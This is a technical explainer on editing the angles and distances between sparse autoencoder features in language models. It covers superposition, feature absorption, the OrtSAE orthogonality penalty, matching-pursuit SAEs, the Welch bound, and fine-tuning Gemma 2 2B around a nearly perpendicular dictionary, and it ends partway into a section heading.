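# Editing the distances and angles between sparse autoencoder features: risks and side effects

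## What it means to edit the relations between features

A large language model turns each token of text (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers. Each layer rewrites the list, and the model uses the final version to predict the next token. The list at a given layer is the model's activation, a vector (or arrow) in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A single number in it seldom has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network, trained after the model, that rebuilds the activation as a sum of a few features chosen from a very large set. One feature may respond to legal citations and another to words that begin with S. Each feature has its own direction in the activation space.

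Most work with SAEs handles features one at a time. Someone finds the feature for a concept, turns it up or off, and watches what the model does. But features are directions with angles and distances between them, and this relational geometry can be edited too. A geometry edit might push two overlapping directions apart, or bend a group of them towards a circle. Since all the features share one space, changing one relation may well disturb others.

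### From activation to features and back

Take an activation $x$ with $n$ numbers in it and an SAE with $m$ features, where $m$ is much larger than $n$. The encoder computes the feature activations $f$, and the decoder turns them back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\, d_i$$

Each row of $W_{enc}$ is a vector for one feature. Its dot product with $x$ gives a score, the bias $b_{enc}$ shifts the score, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of the scores to zero. In the basic design, $\sigma$ is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero; a TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest scores. The decoder then multiplies each nonzero activation $f_i$ by that feature's decoder direction $d_i$ and adds up the results. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used test suite for SAEs, gives the standard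 training objective as $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|f\|_1$. The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes activating many features or activating them strongly. The decoder directions have length 1, so $f_i$ alone measures the strength of a feature.

A feature therefore has two vectors, one for detecting and one for writing, which can point in different directions. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports an average cosine of about 0.8 between the two for SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 9B, and well below that for SAEs on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Below, the angle between two features means the angle between their decoder directions.

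### Why the directions overlap

At most $n$ directions can be mutually perpendicular in a space of $n$ dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks can store more than $n$ features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. They trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72° apart (a cosine of 0.31). Overlaps can be smaller in larger spaces, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$, but a dictionary with more features than dimensions can never bring every overlap to zero.

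When two features' directions are not orthogonal, a reading along one direction picks up a little of the other feature whenever that other feature is active. This interference does little harm if the network's features are rarely active together and a ReLU filters out the small false readings.

On that account overlap is a pure cost, and pushing directions apart looks like an obvious improvement. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give a reason for caution. They trained small autoencoders on lists of which words occur in passages of Wikipedia, so that the true features were known in advance. With $w_i$ as the direction for word $i$, the network's estimate of that word is

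$$\hat{f}_i = \sigma\Big(\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i}\langle w_i, w_j\rangle f_j + b_i\Big)$$

and the sum in the middle is the interference. For unrelated words it is noise. But "December" and "Christmas" turn up in the same passages, so the contribution of "December" pushes the estimate for "Christmas" the right way. Networks with little room, or with a training penalty on large weights, made use of this, and the twelve months settled into a circle. An edit that made every pair as perpendicular as possible would remove that help along with the noise. These are toy networks trained on word lists, so how much of the overlap in a real SAE is useful remains open.

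Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, carry the point over to SAEs trained on a language model, Pythia 160M. They define the effective interference between two features as

$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij}$$

where $\rho$ is the cosine, $\pi$ is how often both features are active at once, and $M$ is the average product of their activations when they are. Suppose $M$ is 4 for two pairs of features. A pair with cosine 0.6 that fires together once in a thousand tokens scores 0.0024. A pair with cosine 0.1 that fires together once in ten scores 0.04, about seventeen times as much. Anyone who picks targets by angle alone would go after the wrong pair.

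### The cosine matrix and the distance matrix

Two tables hold the relational geometry of a dictionary. The cosine matrix has the entry $C_{ij} = d_i \cdot d_j$ for every pair of features, and the distance matrix has $D_{ij} = \|d_i - d_j\|$. For directions of length 1 each determines the other, since

$$D_{ij} = \sqrt{2 - 2C_{ij}}$$

The angle between two unit-length directions determines the distance between them, so perpendicular directions are 1.41 apart and opposite ones are 2 apart. Activations vary in length, so an edit can change the distance between two of them without changing the angle. Rotating the whole dictionary changes none of the distances or angles between features, so it doesn't count as a geometry edit here.

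A table for a dictionary of 65,536 features covers more than two billion pairs, so researchers usually work with a summary. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) takes each feature's largest absolute cosine with any other feature and averages these values over the dictionary. An average of 0 means that no two features overlap.

The best-known hint that the entries might mean something comes from word vectors, where the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the step from "king" to "queen", so the four words form a parallelogram. In *The Geometry of Concepts* (2025, first circulated in 2024), Li, Michaud and colleagues looked for such shapes in Gemma 2 2B. They computed the difference between every pair of vectors and grouped similar differences, because a group of matching differences would reveal a shared relation, such as country to capital. Among SAE decoder directions they found mostly noise. They then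 turned to the model's own early activations, where quadruples like Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern were badly bent too. One cause was word length, which has a strong direction of its own, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words. After they projected out such distractors, clean parallelograms and trapezoids appeared in the activations, though people often cite this result as a finding about SAE features.

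The same study did establish a coarser pattern in SAE features. Those that tend to fire in the same stretch of text also lie close together, and the match was far beyond chance. The features for code and mathematics, for example, form one region.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) give a clearer example in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They grouped SAE decoder directions by cosine similarity alone, then rebuilt activations using one group at a time. In the openly available models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, some of these reconstructions placed the days of the week or the months of the year in order around a circle. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that these models use the circles for calculations such as counting forward from a given day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) studies the weekday circle further by swapping all seven days into the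 same sentence. This tests whether points that fall between two days have moved around the circle or have only been shifted by their context.

There is also a practical reason to edit features in groups. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds that SAEs cover a curved structure with many local, partly redundant features. No single feature captures the curve, and the paper argues for manipulating the whole structure.

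### Changing one feature and changing a relation

Ordinary interventions leave both matrices unchanged. Ablating a feature sets its activation $f_i$ to zero, and clamping it holds $f_i$ at a chosen value regardless of the text. Neither changes $d_i$ or any cosine. A geometry edit targets the entries of the matrices, or the same relations among activations.

The overlap between two feature directions determines how far a change to one feature spills onto the other. For example, the unit directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ have a cosine of 0.6. Steering the model by 5 units along $d_1$ adds $(5, 0)$ to the activation, which raises the second feature's reading, its projection onto $d_2$, by $5 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 0.8 = 3$. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, use the general form, in which adding $\delta$ along feature $j$ shifts the reading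 of feature $k$ by $\delta\, d_j \cdot d_k$. The argument for separating directions is that it reduces this spillover. At a cosine of 0.1, the same steering would raise the second reading by only 0.5.

An SAE computes a feature's activation using an encoder vector, a bias and a cut-off, whereas the figure of 3 is a projection onto a decoder direction. If the second feature's score starts at zero and must reach 4 for the feature to activate, a rise of 3 leaves it inactive. Costa and Tolooshams point out that encoder overlap is also asymmetric, so feature 1 can disturb feature 2's activation more than feature 2 disturbs feature 1's.

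### Three places to make the edit

The first place to edit these relations is the dictionary. Researchers can train an SAE with a penalty on overlap, or alter the decoder directions of a finished one. This changes the description of the model without changing the model itself. In the example above, someone could redraw $d_2$ at right angles to $d_1$, and the new table would show a cosine of zero, but any later layer that reads along the old $d_2$ would still receive its 3 units.

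The same model can yield quite different SAE dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting point. With 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, two runs shared just 30% of them. A feature counted as shared when its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same feature in the other run. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, find that the features which fail to reappear carry little of the signal individually and tend to divide the same small subspaces in different ways. So the angle between two particular features may be specific to one training run even where the subspace they span is not. A new dictionary affects the model's behaviour only when someone steers with its directions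 or routes the model's activations through the SAE.

Editing activations during a run affects the model's computation. Steering adds a vector to the activations, and patching copies in activations from another run. These edits can move one representation closer to another or along a curve, but their effect ends with the run.

The last place to make an edit is the model's weights, where it affects every later input. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) uses LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, to pull Llama 3.1 8B's representation of character counts towards a helix. It measures the positions with linear probes rather than an SAE. A weight change can also involve an SAE without being a geometry edit. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) trains the model to work better with a frozen SAE, so the angles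 between the SAE's dictionary directions don't change.

The angles between features do not by themselves determine what a model computes. Elhage and colleagues note that one can apply a linear transformation to a model's word vectors, undo it in the weights that follow, and get a model that computes the same outputs. The transformation can change the angles by stretching the space. So a weight edit does harm when the layers that use the edited directions fail to adjust, and the outcome probably depends on how much of the network can change during training.

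### What can go wrong, and how to measure it

The simplest check is reconstruction error, the average of $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ over many activations. It rises if an overlap penalty forces the dictionary away from the directions that reconstruct the activations well. It can also rise if the model's weights change after the SAE is trained.

A small error in the wrong direction can still hurt, so researchers also splice the SAE into the model, replacing $x$ with $\hat{x}$, and measure the loss on next-token prediction. Karvonen and colleagues report this as the loss recovered,

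$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{orig} - H_0}$$

where $H_{orig}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ the loss with the SAE in place, and $H_0$ the loss when zeros replace the activation. As *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) spells out, an SAE that outputs only zeros scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%. With losses of 2.5, 2.8 and 10 the score is 96%, which sounds better than it is, because zeroing a layer is a catastrophe and almost anything beats it. Chen and colleagues cite a harsher yardstick: splicing an SAE into GPT-4 raised its loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

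Feature splitting and feature absorption concern the quality of the features. Splitting replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) detect it with a probe, a simple classifier limited to $k$ features. If allowing one more feature raises the probe's F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) by more than 0.03, they count it as a split. One SAE, for instance, had separate features for words starting with "L" and with "l", a kind of split that is often harmless.

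Absorption is worse because the feature looks reliable but fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. Chanin and colleagues found a feature for words beginning with S that stayed silent on "short". A feature specific to "short" activated instead, and its decoder direction contained part of the "starts with S" direction. Sparsity training favors this because one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than two, and a toy model with four features reproduces it. Their absorption rate is the fraction of words classified correctly by an ordinary probe for which the general features fail and ablation shows a single other feature acting in their place. This measure misses partial cases, which the version in *SAEBench* is meant to catch. Absorption matters for geometry edits because it adds part of one feature's direction to another's, creating overlap that a penalty on angles might remove.

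To check whether an edit has harmed the model's performance on unrelated tasks, researchers compare its accuracy before and after the edit on general benchmarks such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. An edit to the SAE's dictionary alone can't change this accuracy unless the SAE's output is fed back into the model during the test.

Some of the available scores deserve little weight. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the measures in the *SAEBench* suite, though not absorption. One of the six, targeted probe perturbation, should matter a great deal here because it tests whether ablating the features for one class leaves the other classes unaffected. In one common setting, its average score was 0.094, and two single runs had to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be meaningful. In another, the score fell as SAEs trained for longer. No other measure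 in the audit distinguished between SAEs as clearly as reconstruction error did.

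## Pushing dictionary features apart during SAE training

Absorption makes features overlap, which suggests penalizing small angles between them while the SAE trains. In *OrtSAE*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) did this for dictionaries of 65,536 features and reported 65% less absorption with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. They changed only the dictionary, whereas Miller and colleagues also adapt the language model to a dictionary trained with a similar penalty.

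### How absorption produces overlap

Chanin and colleagues built a small example with four concepts whose directions were perpendicular in a 50-dimensional space. Each concept added a vector of length 1 along its direction when it was present. Concept 0 was present 25% of the time and the other three 5% each. They trained an SAE with four features on sums of these vectors. When the concepts appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four.

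The next experiment keeps the same setup, with concept 1 still appearing 5% of the time, but now only when concept 0 is also present, just as the word "short" always starts with S. The feature for concept 0 keeps the right decoder direction but does not activate when concept 1 is present. The feature for concept 1 writes the directions of both concepts. The features for concepts 2 and 3 are still correct.

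The sparsity term explains this. Let $p$ be the direction of the general concept (the parent) and $c$ that of the specific one (the child), and let $\delta$ run from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption. Chanin and colleagues consider encoder vectors $e$ and decoder directions $d$ of this form:

$$e_p = p - \delta c, \quad e_c = c, \qquad d_p = p, \quad d_c = c + \delta p$$

If only the parent is present, the two features activate at 1 and 0, and the output is $p$. If both are present, they activate at $1-\delta$ and 1, and the output is

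$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$$

So the reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. But the total activation on the second kind of input is $2-\delta$, so more absorption always lowers the sparsity penalty. With the probabilities above, the average total for the pair falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

This proof allows $d_c$ to grow longer than 1. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works through the case where directions keep length 1. The total for an input with both concepts then falls from 2 to 1.41 instead of 1. A TopK SAE has no penalty on the size of activations, but full absorption still frees one of its $k$ slots. Chanin and colleagues saw the same pattern in a 12-concept version that used a TopK SAE.

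When the nesting was imperfect, with the child appearing without its parent 5% of the time, the activation of the parent's feature still dropped from 1 to 0.67 on inputs that contained both.

The cosine between the two decoder directions is

$$\cos(d_p, d_c) = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}}$$

which is 0 without absorption, 0.45 halfway and 0.71 at the end. A penalty on cosines therefore makes the SAE pay for the overlap that sparsity rewards. If the penalty squares the cosine, as OrtSAE's does, the first bit of absorption remains cheap. At $\delta = 0.1$ the SAE saves 0.095 units of activation on an input with both concepts, and the squared cosine is only 0.01. At $\delta = 1$ the saving is 0.59 and the squared cosine 0.5. In this model the penalty can shrink absorption but can't bring it to zero.

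Overlaps in real SAEs are smaller than in the toy model. In the Gemma SAE where the feature for "short" had absorbed "starts with S", its decoder direction had a cosine of 0.12 with a probe for the initial S. The main "starts with S" feature had a cosine about five times as large, but the "short" feature activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction. When Chanin and colleagues removed that component, ablating the "short" feature no longer affected the model's spelling. They report that absorbing features usually have cosines of 0.05 to 0.15, and a squared penalty on overlaps of that size is very small.

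### The OrtSAE penalty

OrtSAE starts from a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so that some tokens can have more active features than others. It adds one term to the loss:

$$L = L_{MSE} + \lambda L_{sparsity} + \alpha L_{aux} + \gamma L_{orth}$$

$L_{aux}$ revives features that have stopped activating, and Korznikov and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.25. The new term is

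$$L_{orth} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{i \in C_k}\Big(\max_{j \in C_k,\, j \neq i}\cos(d_i, d_j)\Big)^2$$

Here $C_1, \dots, C_K$ are random chunks of the dictionary, redrawn at every training step. The penalty for each feature is the square of its cosine similarity to the most similar other feature in its chunk. Splitting 65,536 features into eight chunks of 8,192 cuts the number of comparisons to about an eighth of what comparing every pair would require.

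Any given pair of features lands in the same chunk at about one training step in eight, so the penalty on that pair is intermittent. Smaller chunks make it less frequent. Increasing the number of chunks from 4 to 64 raised the average nearest-neighbour cosine from 0.10 to 0.20, which is still below the level of an ordinary SAE. The penalty also excludes negative cosines, so features that point in opposite directions are not penalised. It does not depend on how often two features are active together, which is central to Costa and Tolooshams's measure of interference.

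A version that computes the term every fifth step, with five times the weight, took only 11% longer to train than plain BatchTopK.

### What changed in the features

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and 500 million tokens of web text, with an average of 25 to 130 active features per token. Korznikov and colleagues compared OrtSAE with a ReLU SAE, a BatchTopK SAE and a Matryoshka SAE. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries, in which a small first group of features must reconstruct the activation on its own, so those features tend to represent general concepts.

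The headline numbers come from layer 12 at 70 active features. Absorption fell by 65%, or 0.17 in absolute terms, which implies a drop from roughly 0.26 to 0.09. (An appendix on chunk sizes gives rates of 0.15 to 0.20 for the same layer, which is hard to reconcile with that.) Composition, the merging of independent concepts such as "red" and "square" into a single "red square" feature, fell by 15%. The tests at layer 20 of Gemma and of Llama 3 8B, also with 70 active features, show how the methods compare:

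| SAE | Explained variance | Nearest cosine | Composition | Absorption | Spurious correlation removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 | 0.308 |
| Gemma, Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 | 0.385 |
| Gemma, OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 | 0.322 |
| Llama, BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.327 | 0.461 | 0.148 | 0.103 |
| Llama, Matryoshka | 0.722 | 0.149 | 0.323 | 0.022 | 0.191 |
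| Llama, OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.107 | 0.316 | 0.070 | 0.151 |

Absorption was 57% lower than with BatchTopK in Gemma and 53% lower in Llama, somewhat smaller reductions than the headline figure. Composition was about 31% lower in both models, twice the headline reduction. The published table has one figure per SAE and doesn't show the spread across random seeds.

Matryoshka has far less absorption than OrtSAE in Gemma, 0.015 against 0.095, even though OrtSAE has the wider angles, so overlap between decoder directions cannot be the whole problem. Jin and colleagues, who propose a rival method, object that OrtSAE works on decoder geometry, whereas absorption is defined by which features activate. Their own penalty uses cosines only to find suspicious pairs of features, then penalizes the SAE for splitting one concept between them. Suppose a concept is present at strength 1 on 100 inputs. One feature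 that covers them all has a norm across the batch of $\sqrt{100} = 10$, while two features that cover 50 each have norms adding up to $2\sqrt{50} = 14.1$, so using one feature lowers the loss.

Korznikov and colleagues base their claim of "9% more distinct features" on a test that counts a feature as unique if its cosine with every feature of a comparison SAE is below 0.2. By that test, 9% of OrtSAE features were unique, against 1.5% for BatchTopK. But a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would nearly always pass. The composition score has a similar weakness. It measures how well a second, smaller SAE can rebuild the decoder directions from a few shared parts, and random directions would be very hard to rebuild this way.

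A test with GPT-4o-mini gives better evidence that the new features mean something. The model wrote descriptions of 1,000 features, then used them to predict where each feature would activate, and it did about as well for OrtSAE as for the other designs. Some individual cases are also convincing. For example, a BatchTopK feature that activates only on the word "Queen" is close to the sum of two OrtSAE features, one for "Queen" and one for royal titles in general.

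On downstream tasks nothing got clearly worse than with BatchTopK:

- Spurious correlation removal, which ablates features to stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue such as gender, improved by 6% at layer 12. At layer 20 the gain was 0.014 in Gemma and 0.048 in Llama.
- Targeted probe perturbation improved slightly, though Chanin's audit gives reason to doubt small differences on that test.
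- Sparse probing, which tries to classify concepts from a handful of features, came out level.
- RAVEL, which tries to change one attribute of an entity without disturbing its others, also came out level.

Matryoshka beat OrtSAE on the first two.

### The cost in reconstruction

Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. It fell by 0.007 in both layer-20 tests, so the unexplained part grew by about 4% in Gemma and 3% in Llama. When spliced into Gemma at layer 12, OrtSAE also gave a slightly higher loss than a BatchTopK SAE. The loss was 2.5319 with OrtSAE, 2.5312 with BatchTopK, and 2.4533 with no SAE. At 40 active features the gap between the two SAEs was a little wider, with losses of 2.5646 for OrtSAE and 2.5623 for BatchTopK.

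An earlier informal test, on a one-layer model with 8,192 features, found a larger loss in reconstruction quality. A perpendicularity penalty lowered the reconstruction score from 0.846 to 0.828, even with one more active feature on average (18 instead of 17). The shortfall from a perfect score grew by 12%. This score and OrtSAE's may not measure the same quantity, and the penalty was cruder, since it summed the mean cosine, the mean nearest-neighbour cosine and the single largest cosine in the dictionary. The dictionary was 16 times as wide as the activation, compared with 28 times for OrtSAE on Gemma, so crowding was not obviously worse. The form and weight of the penalty probably matter more.

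Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*, go further and argue that separation improves reconstruction. They edited feature activations, not decoder angles. Using existing SAEs for GPT-2 Small, Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B, they collected the feature activations for months, weekdays and chemical elements, grouped them into clusters, and shifted whole clusters by steps of increasing size. Reconstruction error fell as the clusters moved apart. For months in Pythia, the average distance between cluster centres rose from 8.2 at the smallest step to 13.7 at the largest, while the error fell from 471 to 248. The correlations between distance and error were −0.89, −0.97 and −0.93 for the three models.

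Sun and colleagues' procedure can't establish that this relationship is causal, as they claim. The optimizer chose the direction of each shift to minimize a loss that already included the reconstruction error, so longer steps in that direction could lower the error whatever happened to the distances. As a check, they replaced the other term in the loss, which preserved the overall pattern of distances, with one that rewarded separation. The new term contributed almost nothing, so the shifts were still determined by the error. A fair test would move the clusters apart by the same amounts in directions chosen without regard to the error. Their data also include a counterexample, the last step for weekdays in Gemma, where the distance grew from 1,125 to 1,241 and the error rose from 36.1 to 38.0. The study gives little reason to expect widening decoder angles to improve reconstruction.

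### Overlap that may be real

A uniform penalty discourages every positive overlap between features, including any that exist in the language model itself. If the model stores "dog" and "cat" with a shared component, a dictionary that puts them at right angles misdescribes the model. How serious the error is depends on how the concepts are related.

For a strict parent and child the risk is smaller than it looks. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use an identity that holds for any $\lambda$, with $z_p$ and $z_c$ as the activations of the two features:

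$$z_p\,p + z_c\,c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,p + z_c\,(c - \lambda p)$$

If the child is active only when the parent is, and $\lambda$ is not negative, both sides describe the same activation and each feature is active on the same inputs as before. If the cosine between $p$ and $c$ is 0.6, setting $\lambda = 0.6$ makes the new child direction perpendicular to the parent, with no reconstruction error. The only drawback is that the total activation rises from 2 to 2.4, assuming directions of length 1 and both concepts at strength 1. So the data alone don't determine the angle between a general feature and a feature nested strictly inside it, and a penalty can set that angle to 90° without erasing anything. A negative $\lambda$ moves the parent's direction into the child, which is absorption.

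This doesn't work for siblings, since "dog" often appears without "cat". To make them orthogonal and still reconstruct both exactly, the SAE needs another active feature for what they share. That may be an improvement, as with the royal titles. But some groups have no shared part to separate out. For example, if the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours have a cosine of 0.62, and a plane can hold at most four directions with no positive cosine between any two. The penalty would push an SAE either to describe the circle with fewer features or to tilt the features out of the circle's plane. Korznikov and colleagues didn't test groups of this kind.

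Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, propose a weaker requirement, based on earlier findings that language models store parents and children in perpendicular directions but let siblings overlap. They call it conditional orthogonality. If $\ell(i)$ is the level of feature $i$ in a hierarchy, the requirement is

$$d_i \cdot d_j = 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad \ell(i) \neq \ell(j)$$

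and features at the same level may stand at any angle.

Their matching-pursuit SAE changes the encoder rather than imposing this with a penalty, which would require knowing the levels. The encoder picks the feature whose direction best matches the activation, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder for a fixed number of steps. In the earlier example with $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, an activation of $(5, 0)$ gives $d_2$ a reading of 3 purely through overlap. The matching-pursuit encoder picks $d_1$ first and subtracts $(5, 0)$. The remainder is zero, so $d_2$ no longer gets a false reading, even though the angle between the two features is the same.

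The method guarantees only that each remainder is perpendicular to the feature chosen just before it. The remainder may not be perpendicular to earlier features, and the next feature's direction may not be perpendicular to any of the features already chosen. Costa, Fel and colleagues found that in practice the remainders were nearly perpendicular to all the features already chosen.

They tested the design on 20 synthetic concepts: 11 parents, three of which had three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed parents into children. A Matryoshka SAE kept the levels apart but gave siblings falsely negative overlaps. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered both the separation between levels and the overlap between siblings when that overlap was moderate, but it also failed when the overlap was strong. They did not include OrtSAE, so the experiment does not directly compare the two approaches.

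Results on real models suggest that a good dictionary doesn't need wide angles between all its features. Costa, Fel and colleagues measured how much a feature can overlap in total with a group of others. Features in the matching-pursuit dictionaries overlapped more than those in ordinary ones, but the features active together on a given input overlapped less. The matching-pursuit dictionaries also reconstructed activations better with the same number of active features. This evidence comes mainly from vision models such as CLIP and DINOv2, with only preliminary results for language. The researchers warn that the method may work poorly for flat or tangled concepts, and that picking the best feature at each step doesn't guarantee the best overall set.

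### Whether larger dictionaries remove the overlap

All of this assumes that overlap from splitting and absorption needs a special remedy. The usual account is that features keep splitting into narrower ones as a dictionary grows. Chanin and colleagues found that absorption gets worse in wider SAEs and in sparser ones.

The earlier *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* divides the features of a larger SAE into those that resemble features of a smaller one and those that are new. Adding the new features to the smaller SAE improved its reconstruction, while adding the similar ones made it worse. So a larger SAE learns new concepts as well as finer versions of those in the smaller one.

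Peng and colleagues dispute the usual account more directly. They trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for search and comparison. In the SAEs with 4,096 features, about 70% of the features had a counterpart, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in all five larger sizes. They argue that a small dictionary represents the most common concepts, and a larger one keeps those and adds rarer ones. They prove a version of this for data that consist of sparse concepts, though the proof guarantees it for only a shrinking fraction of the dictionary.

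Their theory also predicts that general features lost to splitting should return, and in some cases they did. In an SAE with 512 features, one feature covered at least 88% of the test items in each of the groups starting with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 features, the best feature for "a" covered only 24% of the "ab" items and 34% of the "ap" items. The separate "ap" feature's direction was 0.84 parts "ap" and 0.34 parts "a", much like the absorbing direction in the toy model. With 131,072 features, a general "a" feature again covered at least 93% of every group. Across 22 features for such prefixes, the median cosine fell from 0.144 at 32,768 features to 0.008 at 131,072, without any penalty on angles.

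Those last two SAEs differed in their number of active features as well as in size, with 64 per text in the smaller one and 128 in the larger. When Peng and colleagues gave the small SAEs 128 as well, the dip in the "a" feature disappeared. They suggest that too tight a limit on active features may be the main cause of splitting. *HiPACE* (2026) also points to the number of active features and uses it to derive a boundary that predicts when the learned features change form in synthetic data.

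Other results suggest that features that persist may not be the model's true ones. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 training runs on synthetic data with 256 known features, many of them nested. No run recovered all 256, and in every setting runs matched fewer than 4% of them on average. The SAEs still reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but used about ten times too many active features. Splitting occurred in 5 of the 20 runs with 512 SAE features. The seed-dependent features that Gerasimov and colleagues found are another reason for caution, although Peng and colleagues find that common features are the most likely to persist.

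Peng and colleagues have not yet tested their account on language model activations, which OrtSAE was trained on. If it holds there, much of the overlap that OrtSAE removes comes from having too few features, and the penalty would have little overlap left to remove in an SAE with enough of them. Training SAEs with and without the penalty on the same activations, while varying the limit on active features separately from dictionary size, would show how much of the overlap comes from having too few features.

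## Fine-tuning a language model around a nearly perpendicular dictionary

Miller and colleagues go further than OrtSAE, the penalty of Korznikov and colleagues, by making the language model compute through the dictionary. They train an SAE with a penalty on overlap between features, insert it in the middle of Gemma 2 2B so that every activation passes through it, and fine-tune the model to work with it. This is the most direct test so far of whether wider angles between features let someone change one feature of a working model without disturbing the rest. The strongest penalty made feature swaps succeed more often, with no visible loss on school mathematics, the only subject they tested.

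### Training the dictionary, then the model

Miller and colleagues began with a ready-made TopK SAE from the SAEBench suite. It has 65,536 features and sits after layer 13 of the model's 26, where an activation has 2,304 numbers. They let it keep 20 features per token and trained it further on MetaMathQA, a collection of about 395,000 school-style maths problems with worked solutions. The loss was

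$$\frac{\|\hat{x}-x\|}{\|x\|} + \lambda \sum_{i<j} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2$$

The first term is the relative reconstruction error, which is 0 for a perfect SAE and 1 for one that outputs only zeros. The second adds up the squared cosines between pairs of features. Unlike OrtSAE's penalty, it counts every pair and treats positive and negative cosines alike. Two billion pairs are too many to compute at every step, so each step applies the penalty to 1,024 randomly drawn features. Any given pair is included about once in 4,096 steps.

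They trained four versions, with $\lambda$ set to 0, $10^{-6}$, $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$. Even the small nonzero weights can matter because the sum has more than half a million terms.

Next they froze the decoder directions and fine-tuned the model on the same maths problems. LoRA matrices adjusted the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and the SAE's encoder could change too. Because the decoder was frozen, this stage could not undo the new angles. The whole procedure took about 24 hours on four large GPUs.

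The version without the penalty ($\lambda = 0$) also went through both stages, so any difference between it and the others comes from the penalty. Among features that activated at least once in the test data, total overlap fell each time $\lambda$ rose.

### The least overlap that geometry allows

With more features than dimensions, some overlap must remain. The Welch bound is the smallest possible average overlap for $m$ directions in $n$ dimensions, and it has a short proof.

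Every entry on the diagonal of the cosine matrix $C$ is 1, so its eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches space along its main axes) add up to $m$. At most $n$ of them can differ from zero, because the directions span only $n$ dimensions. The sum of their squares is smallest when those $n$ eigenvalues are equal, at $m/n$ each, and then it comes to $m^2/n$. This sum equals the sum of all the squared entries of $C$. Subtracting the $m$ ones on the diagonal and dividing by the remaining $m(m-1)$ entries gives a lower limit on the mean squared cosine, $\mu$:

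$$\mu \;\geq\; \frac{m-n}{n(m-1)} = \frac{63{,}232}{2{,}304 \times 65{,}535} \approx 0.00042$$

The square root is 0.0205, so in this root-mean-square sense the features can't do better than about 88.8° apart.

A dictionary twice as large would have almost the same floor, 0.0206. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions have a root-mean-square cosine of $1/\sqrt{2304} = 0.0208$, so a random dictionary would nearly reach the floor without any training, and a low average is easy to achieve. A penalty is useful only for removing the few large overlaps. In the ordinary Gemma SAE that Korznikov and colleagues tested at layer 20, the average cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour was 0.354, and one pair at that cosine adds as much to the penalty as 300 pairs at the floor.

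The small overlaps still add up, because each feature has 65,535 others to overlap with. At the floor, the squared cosines between one feature and all the rest sum to $m/n - 1$ on average, which is 27.4 here, compared with 1 for the feature's squared cosine with itself.

### What the theorem bounds

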